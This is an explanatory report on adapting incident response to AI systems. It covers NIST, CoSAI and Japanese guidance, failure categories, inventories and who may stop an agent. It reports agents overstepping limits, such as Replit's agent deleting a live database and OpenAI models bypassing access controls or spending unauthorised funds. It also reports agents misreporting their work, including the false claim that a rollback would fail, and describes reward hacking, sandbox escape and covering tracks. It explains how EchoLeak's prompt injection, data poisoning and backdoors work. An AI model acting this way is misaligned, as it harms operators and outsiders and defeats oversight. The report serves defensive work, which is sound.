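# Incident response for AI systems: detection, automated reporting and root cause analysis

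## What incident response is and what AI systems change

Incident response is the work of preparing for harmful events in computer systems, detecting them, limiting the damage, finding the cause and restoring normal service. An organisation that does it well keeps a written plan, a team with authority to carry it out, and playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for common cases such as ransomware or a stolen password. The practice developed in response to attackers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have attackers too, but they can also cause harm when nobody has broken in, and existing procedures handle that case poorly.

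### The life cycle

The usual reference on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued in 2004, revised in 2012 and replaced in April 2025 with revision 3. That revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence in a computer system, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever its cause. The term "cybersecurity incident" is narrower, covering only occurrences that put the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system at risk without lawful authority, or that break the law or a security or acceptable-use policy.

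Until 2025 the guide drew the work as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk, and mapped the old phases to the new functions:

| Function in revision 3 | What it involves | Older phase |
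|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting policy and deciding who answers for what | Preparation |
| Identify | Knowing the organisation's systems and risks, and feeding lessons back | Preparation; the feeding back of lessons also belongs to the three later phases |
| Protect | Putting safeguards in place | Preparation |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | Detection and analysis |
| Respond | Acting on an incident: triage, containment, investigation, notification | Containment, eradication and recovery |
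| Recover | Restoring the affected systems | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Triage means deciding how serious an alert is, who owns it and how fast they must act. Containment means stopping further harm before anyone knows the cause. Eradication means removing whatever let the harm happen or would let it continue. Root cause analysis traces the harm back to the conditions that caused it and could cause it again.

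NIST made the change because incidents had changed. In 2012 they were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually handle one within a day or two, hold its review and go back to preparing. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want lessons shared as soon as somebody learns them. They also dropped the detailed handling instructions because such details change too often for one static publication. That may be part of why the four phases are still used in practice. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, still called them the "proven" life cycle in his abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May, but he added that each phase needs rethinking when the asset is a model or an agent.

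### What the cycle takes for granted

Suppose a retailer lets an AI system handle customer-service chats and issue refunds. The system is built on a model, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote line by line. The retailer has used the model to build an agent, which works through a task in many steps and acts through tools, here an order database and a payment system. Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the inputs, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its outputs. The reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers is called its chain of thought.

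The model's developer trained it in stages and saved checkpoints, which are copies of its weights at different points in training. One stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Over one weekend, a retailer's AI agent refunds several hundred customers whose return period has expired. As the security team follows its incident response playbook, four assumptions that usually hold for ordinary software start to fail.

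The playbook assumes that somebody can locate the defect. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to find the underlying or systemic root causes and then identify every affected machine so that all flaws can be fixed. In a conventional refund program, an engineer would look for a wrong date comparison and correct it, but no single weight in the model holds the refund policy. The retailer may have written an ambiguous instruction, the agent may have looked up an outdated policy page, and reinforcement learning may have favoured answers that please customers. These would be contributing factors, conditions that together made the incident possible, and correcting one might only make the errors rarer. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) gives this entanglement of models, data and outside services as a main reason root cause analysis is hard.

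It also assumes an input that reproduces the fault. On Monday an engineer sends the agent one of the weekend's messages ten times and gets ten correct refusals. Models commonly choose their words partly at random, and the weekend's conversations also contained earlier messages and retrieved pages that the engineer has not restored. If the agent errs on that message once in a hundred tries, ten reruns will show no error about nine times out of ten. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop met the same difficulty. A failed reproduction therefore does not rule out a fault, so the transcript of the original run becomes far more valuable than a log file usually is.

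Restoring from a clean backup is the first recovery step that Nelson and colleagues list. After an intrusion, this works because a copy from before the break-in does not contain the intruder's changes. An earlier checkpoint of an AI model may still have the fault, for example if the tendency to please customers entered the weights before that checkpoint was saved. A retailer that rents its model from a provider holds no checkpoints and can at best ask for a previous version, which may make different mistakes.

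The last assumption is that there is an intruder to remove. All seven examples of incidents in revision 3 involve an attacker, and its examples of eradication are deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing exploited vulnerabilities. The refund agent used valid credentials and a payment tool that the retailer had given it, so there is nobody to lock out. If a customer had tricked the agent by hiding an instruction in a message (a prompt injection), there would be an attacker, but blocking that customer's account would leave the agent just as vulnerable to the next attacker.

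Containment is the part of incident response that carries over best to AI systems. The retailer can revoke the agent's permission to make payments, reverse the payments and have people answer the chat again without understanding anything about the model's weights. Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, writes in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of an incident can take weeks. She concludes that every system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment that settles what to do with it in the meantime.

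### Attacks on AI and harm from AI

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use, malfunction or compromise of an AI system causes harm or, in a near miss, comes close to causing it. At the May 14, 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed on NIST's behalf to divide these events into two groups (*AI Incident Management*, 2026).

In an AI cybersecurity incident, also called "AI under attack", somebody compromises the security of an AI system, for example through prompt injection, theft of a model or poisoning of its training data. The definition comes from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and industry. It repeats the older wording about confidentiality, integrity and availability, and extends it to other systems that the AI system enables or creates. An AI-induced incident,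 such as the wrong refunds, is harm from the misuse or malfunction of a system whose security is intact. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help with a weapon. Malfunction includes false statements, high scores obtained in ways the designers did not intend, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and failures in critical infrastructure.

Brennen reports that 95% of the 169 AI incidents in a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel and the firm BNH.AI involved no attacker. This is a reason to take incidents without an attacker seriously, but it is weak evidence of their current share. The cases came from public media reports between 1988 and 2021, before today's kind of agents existed, and companies have good reasons to keep intrusions out of the news.

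The categories overlap. An agent that follows a planted instruction and pays out money is both the target of an attack and the direct source of the harm. Raunak and Cihon list under misuse a case in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to train an uncensored copy, which closely resembles model theft. Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that AI can also be involved in an incident without being its target, for example when an attacker uses it to write better phishing messages. Nelson leaves open which of these cases call for new guidance.

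### Guidance that extends the cycle

Several bodies have already adapted the incident response life cycle to AI systems, and the refund agent example helps show how far each adaptation goes. Under the JCDC definition, the example is not an incident because nobody compromised anything.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is the most detailed of them on attacks. The coalition, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, adds AI-specific tasks to each function of revision 3, though the framework's workflow uses the four older phases. For example, under Govern, an organization decides who may put new weights into production. Under Respond, it swaps the model for a safe snapshot, and under Recover, it retrains from a trusted baseline and tests before going live. The summary counts harmful outputs, declining accuracy and biased decisions as AI incidents,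 so the refund case is in scope. But the six sample playbooks all deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data, prompt injection and tampering with an agent's memory, so a retailer with no attacker would have to write its own. The framework also recommends trusted baselines without addressing the hardest part, establishing that a baseline can be trusted.

The Japan AI Safety Institute starts from unexpected behaviour instead. It defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards beyond what society or the organisation will tolerate, and it assesses how far staff can observe and control a system. A company that can control an agent but not observe it can only shut everything down, because it cannot tell which part went wrong. If staff can observe the agent but not control it, they see the harm continue and cannot stop it. The institute describes its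 scheme as an overlay on the existing cycle and leaves implementation guides and procedures for later, so the scheme is more useful for judging readiness than for running a response. Many deployed models have fixed weights, and what changes from day to day is the material around them, such as memory, retrieved documents and connected services, so the institute's premise that AI updates itself during operation needs care.

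In-Q-Tel's 2024 guidebook defines an incident most broadly, as undesirable or unexpected behaviour that causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, with or without intent. The refunds clearly qualify. Brennen's presentation of the guidebook lists nine topics that a response policy must settle, including who makes decisions, how staff reproduce and verify an incident, and when to keep watching a system instead of stopping it. It presents these as questions for each organisation to answer.

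### What NIST has issued since the workshop

On October 16, 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary incident response practices for "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's official term for AI since a recent executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The agencies grouped the practices into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report) and tied them to revision 3.

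The main new element of the agencies' practices is the definition of an "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies or controls its operator uses to limit the task or keep human oversight. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The agencies treat an action that follows from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed, so it is not a control incident. The refund agent might qualify if its errors were significant and the retailer's return policy counted as a limit on its task. Deployers such as the retailer may use the practices, but CISA directed them mainly at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard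 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

NIST published the workshop report in November as Internal Report 8621. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to update Special Publication 800-61 with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also intends to examine how logging and monitoring must change. It has set no deadlines for this work.

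### Whether to extend the cycle or build another

NIST's hesitation over Part B reflects a disagreement among practitioners. Some want to extend existing guidance to cover AI, while others think harm without a breach needs its own procedure and owner.

Responders know little in the first hours of an incident, which favours stretching existing procedures to cover AI over writing separate ones. The Japan AI Safety Institute observes that staff often pick up an AI incident through ordinary security detection, and only later analysis points to the AI system. On the Saturday of the wrong refunds, nobody at the retailer can tell whether the cause is a stolen staff account, a prompt injection or a plain model error. Separate procedures would force staff to choose one before they knew the cause. Revision 3 is also more flexible than its examples suggest. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to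 use whichever life cycle suits them, and to let safety, reputational and AI risks inform decisions during an incident.

The argument on the other side is that an AI failure can go unhandled once the security team has looked and found no intruder. The guide by Nelson and colleagues deals only with cybersecurity events, and it has staff declare an incident when an adverse event meets set criteria. The refund errors may meet none of these criteria, so the team can close the ticket, correctly by its own rules, and no one else has a duty to open another. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, sees the same gap from the side of security chiefs. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports his finding that organisations share no definition of an AI incident and his recommendation of new playbooks with dedicated roles. Porter also predicts that internal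 policy violations, rather than attacks, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. His forecast counts employees who share too much information as well as agents that misbehave.

Some proposals go beyond the single organisation, to incidents that a company's security playbook was not designed to handle. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI and the consequences could be catastrophic.

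Another complaint is that the new guidance protects the wrong people. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures by four AI developers between July and October 2026 of agents that took unauthorised actions in training or evaluation. About half of these incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His own tally of more than 80 incidents is harder to check, and his firm has a commercial interest in the subject. But his criticism of the guidance's audience is sound, because the October practices ask developers to notify those they harm but give affected companies little guidance to follow.

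The two camps differ less than they seem to. The October practices keep the old stages and add a new definition of an incident. An organisation can do the same, with one intake for alerts and one person in command until the facts are clearer. The Coalition for Secure AI's table of roles already fits this approach, with an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and an AI engineer responsible for the technical investigation. But a security cycle does not by itself provide a trigger for incidents that involve no breach, or a named person who must take the case when security hands it over. Until NIST decides on Part B, each organisation has to write both into its own plan.

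## Ways AI systems fail that ordinary incident categories miss

An organisation that writes its own trigger for AI incidents must first know what those incidents look like. Conventional security tools watch for known malicious files, odd logins, suspicious network traffic and programs that crash, and most AI failures produce none of these. The harm comes from the content of an answer or from what an agent did with valid permissions, so responders have to confirm the failure from other records. They also need a first guess at whether the cause is the data, the training, the prompt, the connected tools, the serving infrastructure (the computers and software that run a model for its users) or the user.

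### Attacks through the text a model reads

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents it has fetched as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts database commands into a web form. Programmers can defend a form by checking that each entry has the expected format, but ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

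In a direct prompt injection, the user writes the instruction, as when a customer tricks the refund agent. The transcript shows the message followed by an answer or payment that breaks a rule, while a security tool records only that a logged-in customer used the chat. The user starts the attack, but the cause the retailer can fix is usually in the prompt and the tools. For example, a payment tool that checked the purchase date itself would block the refund regardless of what the model wrote.

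In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read later. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers office workers' questions from their own emails and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the message, followed the instructions and put confidential material into its answer, in a form that the employee's own software then sent out automatically. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix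 in May and published an advisory on June 11.

The employee would have seen something like a broken image. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the email through because it read like a normal message to a person. The data left through a Microsoft service that the security rules allowed, so a tool looking for traffic to unknown addresses had little to detect. The assistant's answer did not mention the email. To confirm such an attack, a responder needs both the answer and a record of the documents the assistant retrieved for it.

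Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production system, but their timeline lists no use of it outside the research, which makes it a near miss. The lack of known victims is not very reassuring, because a victim would have noticed almost nothing.

EchoLeak resulted more from how Microsoft had connected the system than from the model's weights. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts a dozen products with similar flaws and traces them to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Responders can check for this combination without examining the model.

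Poisoned memory and retrieval stores make an indirect injection last. Many assistants look up passages in a document store before they answer, and some agents save notes from one session to the next. Text that an attacker plants there affects every later session that reads it, perhaps weeks afterwards. The transcript of the harmful run then shows an ordinary lookup, and the security log shows a permitted user saving a document. If the refund agent had relied on a false policy page, the retailer could learn only from the page's edit history whether somebody planted it or forgot to update it. When a store has been poisoned, the cause is the data and the permissions that let outsiders write to the store.

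### Attacks on the model itself

In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to a model's training data. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of fake reviews that lead a model to favour certain products. Each answer is plausible on its own, and the bias shows only across many answers. If the developer collected its data from the public web, there was no intrusion for its security tools to record. Confirming the attack requires a record of where the training data came from. A retailer that rents its model has to request that record from the provider.

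A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose, such as a secret phrase. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or tampering with the weights. The model passes its usual tests because they do not contain the phrase. A checksum, a short code computed from a file to detect changes, would reveal that the weights were swapped after release. But if the backdoor entered during training, the official file already contains it, so the checksum will match. The cause then lies with the developer or one of its suppliers, and the first sign may be an odd result that depends on a single detail of the input.

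Extraction attacks steal a model or information from its training data. Copying the file of weights is ordinary data theft, which ordinary tools can detect. But an attacker can also collect large numbers of a model's answers and use them to imitate the model or reconstruct private records from its training data. To security tools, this attacker looks like a customer with a valid key. The attack shows up in the volume and pattern of the queries, so the coalition recommends logging how much text each request and answer contains. The cause may be that the service sets no limits on queries, or that the training data included private records it should never have contained.

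Some attacks fit an ordinary incident category but still have an AI cause. In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, ran agents on a cloud server behind a Google login. The researcher had let an AI write the application on that server, and it contained a flaw that silently disabled the login check (METR, 2026). An attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models, though METR believes no sensitive data was reached. A security team would correctly record a stolen credential and replace the key, but unless somebody also asks who or what wrote the faulty code, the next application may have the same flaw.

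### Wrong answers without an attacker

Drift is a decline in a model's accuracy because the world has changed since training. For example, a model trained on last year's product range will answer this year's questions less well. No single error marks the start, and server monitors show normal response times. The cause is usually in the data, but a fault in the serving infrastructure can produce the same symptoms, as bugs at Anthropic did in 2025. Responders should therefore check what changed in the system before attributing the decline to drift.

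Models also state falsehoods as fluently as facts, a fault commonly called hallucination. Nothing in the transcript marks a false sentence as false, so somebody has to check it against an independent source. Security tools do not help detect these errors. The cause may be in the training, or the model may have lacked a document it needed, which is much easier to correct.

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them rather than tell them the truth or serve their interests. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was sycophantic. The cause can lie in training, as it might for the refund agent. User ratings may rise as the fault gets worse, so a deployer that relies on customer satisfaction to detect trouble would mistake the early signs for good news.

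Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests may alter the tests. The usual dashboard then shows a success, and only the transcript shows how the agent achieved it. The cause usually lies in training. In an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains that when the scoring program does not detect the cheating, it rewards it anyway, which makes cheating more likely next time.

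### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent exceeds its authority when it uses its access for something its operator did not permit. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests, when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The account in Fortune (2025) draws mainly on Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

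The database had presumably received a valid command from a valid account, so an intrusion detector would have had nothing to flag. Masad's remedies suggest that the tools were the main cause. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its systems for restoring an earlier state, and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The freeze had apparently been only an instruction to the agent and did not restrict what it could do.

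The agent also said that a rollback would not work, which was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, still lists the case as a loss of production data. An agent's account of its own actions is model output and can be wrong like any other output. Fortune reports that the agent, when questioned, attributed the deletion to panic, but that is not reliable evidence of the cause. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber warns in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that agents sometimes take an action nobody intended and then report that the task went fine.

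An agent's report can also be accurate and useful. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case from September 2026 in which a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One job involved a test folder containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to files elsewhere. While clearing them out, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It then told the developer to stop because it had broken something. The story rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online, so it is weaker evidence than the Replit case. If it is accurate, Claude Code mistook what it was deleting, whereas Replit's agent ignored a freeze it had been told about, but the first sign in both cases was missing data.

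In some incidents that developers disclosed in autumn 2026, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the limit. By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 incidents on a public page. In one, a government website blocked an OpenAI model's request, and the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its chain of thought included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, on June 26, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered that payment only in September, and Forlini reports that the company learned of most of the 19 incidents months after they happened.

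The delays arise partly because incidents have to be searched for in transcripts. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff preparing files for METR found a fourth case, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the full sweep flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review. It also describes a model that uploaded a malicious software package after reasoning, against the evidence, that the consequences were not real. This false belief led the model to overreach, so the incident record should include both failure modes.

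Outsiders learn even less. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 entries at the end of October 2026, with a median of 70 days between the first action and its disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures gave a full account of the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest because it sells AI security, but its counts can be checked against the disclosures.

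### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

The most systematic collection of such cases comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and non-public information. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which, in METR's judgement, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that agents escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), gave themselves wider permissions, fabricated results and tried to cover their tracks.

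METR drew the incidents from three sources. Eighteen came from its own capability evaluations, selected in a quick, informal review of more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents that an AI agent searched for METR, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents published with a new model, and three from an OpenAI blog post. The last two came anonymously from companies that took part in the assessment. METR excluded evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Nearly half the incidents come from Anthropic's documents, which reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how often its models misbehave.

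METR scored each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far beyond its task an agent knowingly went, and deception measures the steps it took to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, defined by the oversight needed to catch or stop the behaviour. The lowest tier covers staying within the task, the middle of the scale includes getting around routine security or monitoring, and the highest tier covers resisting a human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. The model Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier by how hard a person would find it to achieve the same overreach, or to discover the deception reliably. Seven of the 44 incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 itself, which is a reason to trust the tiers more than the rankings within them.

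Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, but the sample favours that result, because an agent that had erased its traces would probably not appear in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

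### Harm from several agents together

Several agents can cause harm together even when none of them breaks a rule. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that approves any refund under 50 dollars. The first agent splits a 400-dollar refund into nine payments to close the case, and the second correctly approves each one. The payment log shows nine valid transactions, and neither agent's transcript looks alarming on its own. The cause is how the retailer connected the two agents and divided their duties.

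The hospital data case shows a real interaction of this kind between a model and its grader, another model that scores its work. The grader did not consistently treat the bypassed controls as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. In training, such marks could teach the model to repeat the behaviour, though OpenAI has not shown that this happened here. Graders can also misbehave themselves. On October 6, 2026, an OpenAI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

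Few documented cases exist so far of harm that arises only from interaction between agents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a partial example, because individual agents clearly broke rules too. METR still wants investigators to ask whether different instances of a model colluded. Responders can answer that only if they have the transcripts of all the agents involved and a shared identifier that links them.

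### The Coalition for Secure AI's categories against the cases

A shared set of categories should help a responder choose the right owner and playbook quickly. The coalition's framework has two lists of categories, a short one in its summary and a longer one that sorts incidents into data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. The table places some of the cases in each.

| Case | Class in the short list | Class in the longer list |
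|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Adversarial evasion, under performance failures | Indirect prompt injection, under deployment; also data leakage, under data |
| Replit agent deletes the database | None for actions; the nearest is unexpected or harmful outputs | Rogue agentic AI, under deployment |
| Replit agent's false statement about the rollback | Unexpected or harmful outputs | None |
| Key stolen from METR | None | Unauthorised access, under infrastructure |
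| Cheating in METR's evaluations | None | Rogue agentic AI, at a stretch |

EchoLeak is the only case with a clear class in both lists, and the longer list puts it in two classes because that list sorts incidents by both "attack vector and impact area". EchoLeak's vector was an email and its impact was a data leak. The vulnerability record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* classifies EchoLeak as injection, which is accurate about the mechanism, but that class predates language models and doesn't indicate that one was involved.

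The longer list is weakest on malfunctions. It includes hallucinations only when someone exploits them. Drift appears only in the short list, and neither list has an entry for sycophancy, reward hacking or harm from several agents. "Rogue agentic AI" covers incidents as different as a deleted database and the coalition's own example, an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. The longer list also lacks a separate entry for attacks that poison memory or retrieval, although three of the framework's six sample playbooks concern them.

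The gaps matter because the framework tells responders to classify an incident by the longer list during triage. An organisation can keep the list and avoid most of the problems the gaps cause by recording how an incident began separately from what harm it did, and by allowing "unknown" as the origin. Responders could then record Replit's deletion as data loss immediately and settle the argument about its origin later.

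### First signs, records and owners

Much of the evidence needed for agents is simple. One source in Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) says banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did there and whether a person approved it. The table lists the records needed for other failures. Its last column assumes a company with separate security, engineering and product teams. If a company rents its model, the provider has to do the work listed for the model developer, and the company still needs someone to press the provider to do it.

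| Failure mode | First visible sign | Record needed to confirm it | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Answer or action that breaks a rule after an unusual message | Full transcript and the system's instructions at the time | Security, with product engineers |
| Indirect prompt injection | Unrequested content in an answer, or data sent to an odd destination | Documents retrieved, tool calls and outgoing traffic | Security |
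| Poisoned memory or retrieval store | The same wrong answer in separate sessions | Edit history of the store and log of lookups | Owner of the store, with security |
| Poisoned training data | Consistent tilt on one subject | Origin of the training data; answers from earlier versions | Model developer's data team |
| Backdoor | Sudden change of behaviour tied to one detail of the input | Checksum of the weights, training history, and tests with and without that detail | Model developer, with security |
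| Extraction of model or data | Unusual number or pattern of queries | Queries and volume of text for each account | Security, with the serving team |
| Drift | Slow rise in complaints or corrections | Results on a fixed set of tests over time; dated list of system changes | Machine learning engineers |
| Confident false output | Contradiction by a person or another system | Transcript, retrieved documents and an independent source | Product owner |
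| Sycophancy | Rising approval alongside troubling conversations | Reviewed sample of conversations; comparison of model versions | Model developer's safety team |
| Reward hacking | Score too good for the quality of the work | Transcript of the attempt and the grader's reasons for the score | Team that trains or tests the model |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Unexplained change in a system, or a complaint from outside | Systems accessed, actions taken and approvals given | Owner of the agent, with security |
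| Harm from several agents | Bad result although each agent kept to its rules | Transcripts of all the agents, linked by a shared identifier | Owner of the whole workflow |

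## Preparing: inventory, decision rights and records

Preparing for AI incidents means finding out which AI systems the organisation runs, deciding who may stop them, and keeping enough records of what they do for a later investigation. Without this preparation, a responder can't get a transcript or call the owner of a document store.

### Knowing what the organisation runs

On the Saturday of the wrong refunds, the retailer's security team needs to know within minutes which model the agent uses, what the agent can reach and whom to call. An inventory holds those answers. In the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends listing every production model with its owner, data, risks and importance, along with prompts, tools and connections to outside services. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, adds contact lists and a way to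 disable AI features quickly. For the refund agent, the entry might look like this:

| Item | What to record | Use during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, date of the last change | Checking whether the errors began with an update |
| System prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) | Full text and edit history | Finding an ambiguous or recent instruction |
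| Tools | Version, permitted actions, spending limits | Estimating the worst possible harm |
| Credentials | The account or key behind each tool and who can revoke it | Cutting off access without a search |
| Data sources | Policy pages, order database and saved notes, with everyone who can edit them | Finding a false or planted page |
| People | Owner, deputy and the provider's emergency contact | Reaching someone at night |
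| Off switch | Steps to disable the agent and the service that replaces it | Stopping the harm quickly |

A spreadsheet is enough to inventory one agent. For larger numbers, the Japan AI Safety Institute points to the "SBOM for AI" proposed by the G7's cybersecurity working group. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The AI version also covers models, training and datasets, and uses cryptographic hashes, similar to the checksums described earlier, to show that a component is the one on the list. The institute notes that the list records where components came from but does not analyse how the system behaves. The list also goes out of date as soon as somebody connects a new tool, so the institute wants developers and service providers to update it with every change.

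AI features in purchased software are easy to miss because a supplier can add an assistant to an email or accounting program in an ordinary update, without anyone at the customer choosing a model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak, could easily have been recorded only as office software. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) traces unapproved AI use to the gaps between IT security, business units and vendors, where no one group has to look for it. The purchasing team can close part of that gap by asking each supplier which model a feature uses, what data it reads, whether the customer can switch it off separately, and which logs the customer can obtain. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Chief AI Officer Guidebook* (2026) gives the chief AI officer oversight of procurement, so that officer is a sensible owner for the whole inventory.

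### Deciding in advance who may stop it

Brennen asks separately who makes decisions during an incident and who is accountable for the response. CoSAI answers with a responsibility matrix covering five activities and four roles: incident commander, AI engineer, legal and compliance staff, and communications staff. For each activity, one role is accountable and has the final say. Usually another role does the work, and the rest give advice or receive information. The commander is accountable for declaring an incident, taking a model offline and producing the final report. The engineer is accountable for the technical investigation and also carries it out. Legal staff are accountable for external communications.

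CoSAI presents the matrix as an example to adapt. The matrix has no row for several decisions that matter when an agent can act, so the table below shows it alongside one possible set of rules.

| Decision | CoSAI's matrix | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Commander decides, engineer does the work | The same, and any employee may ask for a declaration |
| Take a model offline | Commander decides, engineer acts, legal staff advise | On-call engineer may act alone and then tells the commander |
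| Revoke an agent's tools | No row | Agent's owner or on-call security analyst, without prior approval |
| Halt a training or evaluation run | No row | Any on-call researcher may halt it; a safety lead outside the project approves resumption |
| Suspend deletion of records | No row | Commander, when declaring the incident |
| Notify outsiders | Legal staff decide, communications staff do the work, commander advises | The same, with deputies for nights and weekends |
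| Approve the return to service | No row | Product owner and security lead together, neither of whom made the fix |

Under these rules, stopping a system takes less authority than restarting it. If the retailer stops the refund agent by mistake, staff answer the chat for an afternoon. If it waits for a lawyer to call back on a Saturday night, it may pay several hundred more refunds. A developer that halts a training run loses only the work since the last checkpoint. But stopping a system that people depend on, such as a model that helps a hospital sort emergency patients, can cause harm. The inventory should mark such systems and reserve the decision to stop them for the commander.

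If malicious text turns up in an agent's configuration, one of CoSAI's sample playbooks takes the agent offline before alerting the security operations centre, the team that watches security alerts. This fits the matrix only if the commander has approved the playbook beforehand, so an organisation should put that approval in writing. CoSAI also calls for leadership approval at key stages of recovery but doesn't specify which leaders must give it.

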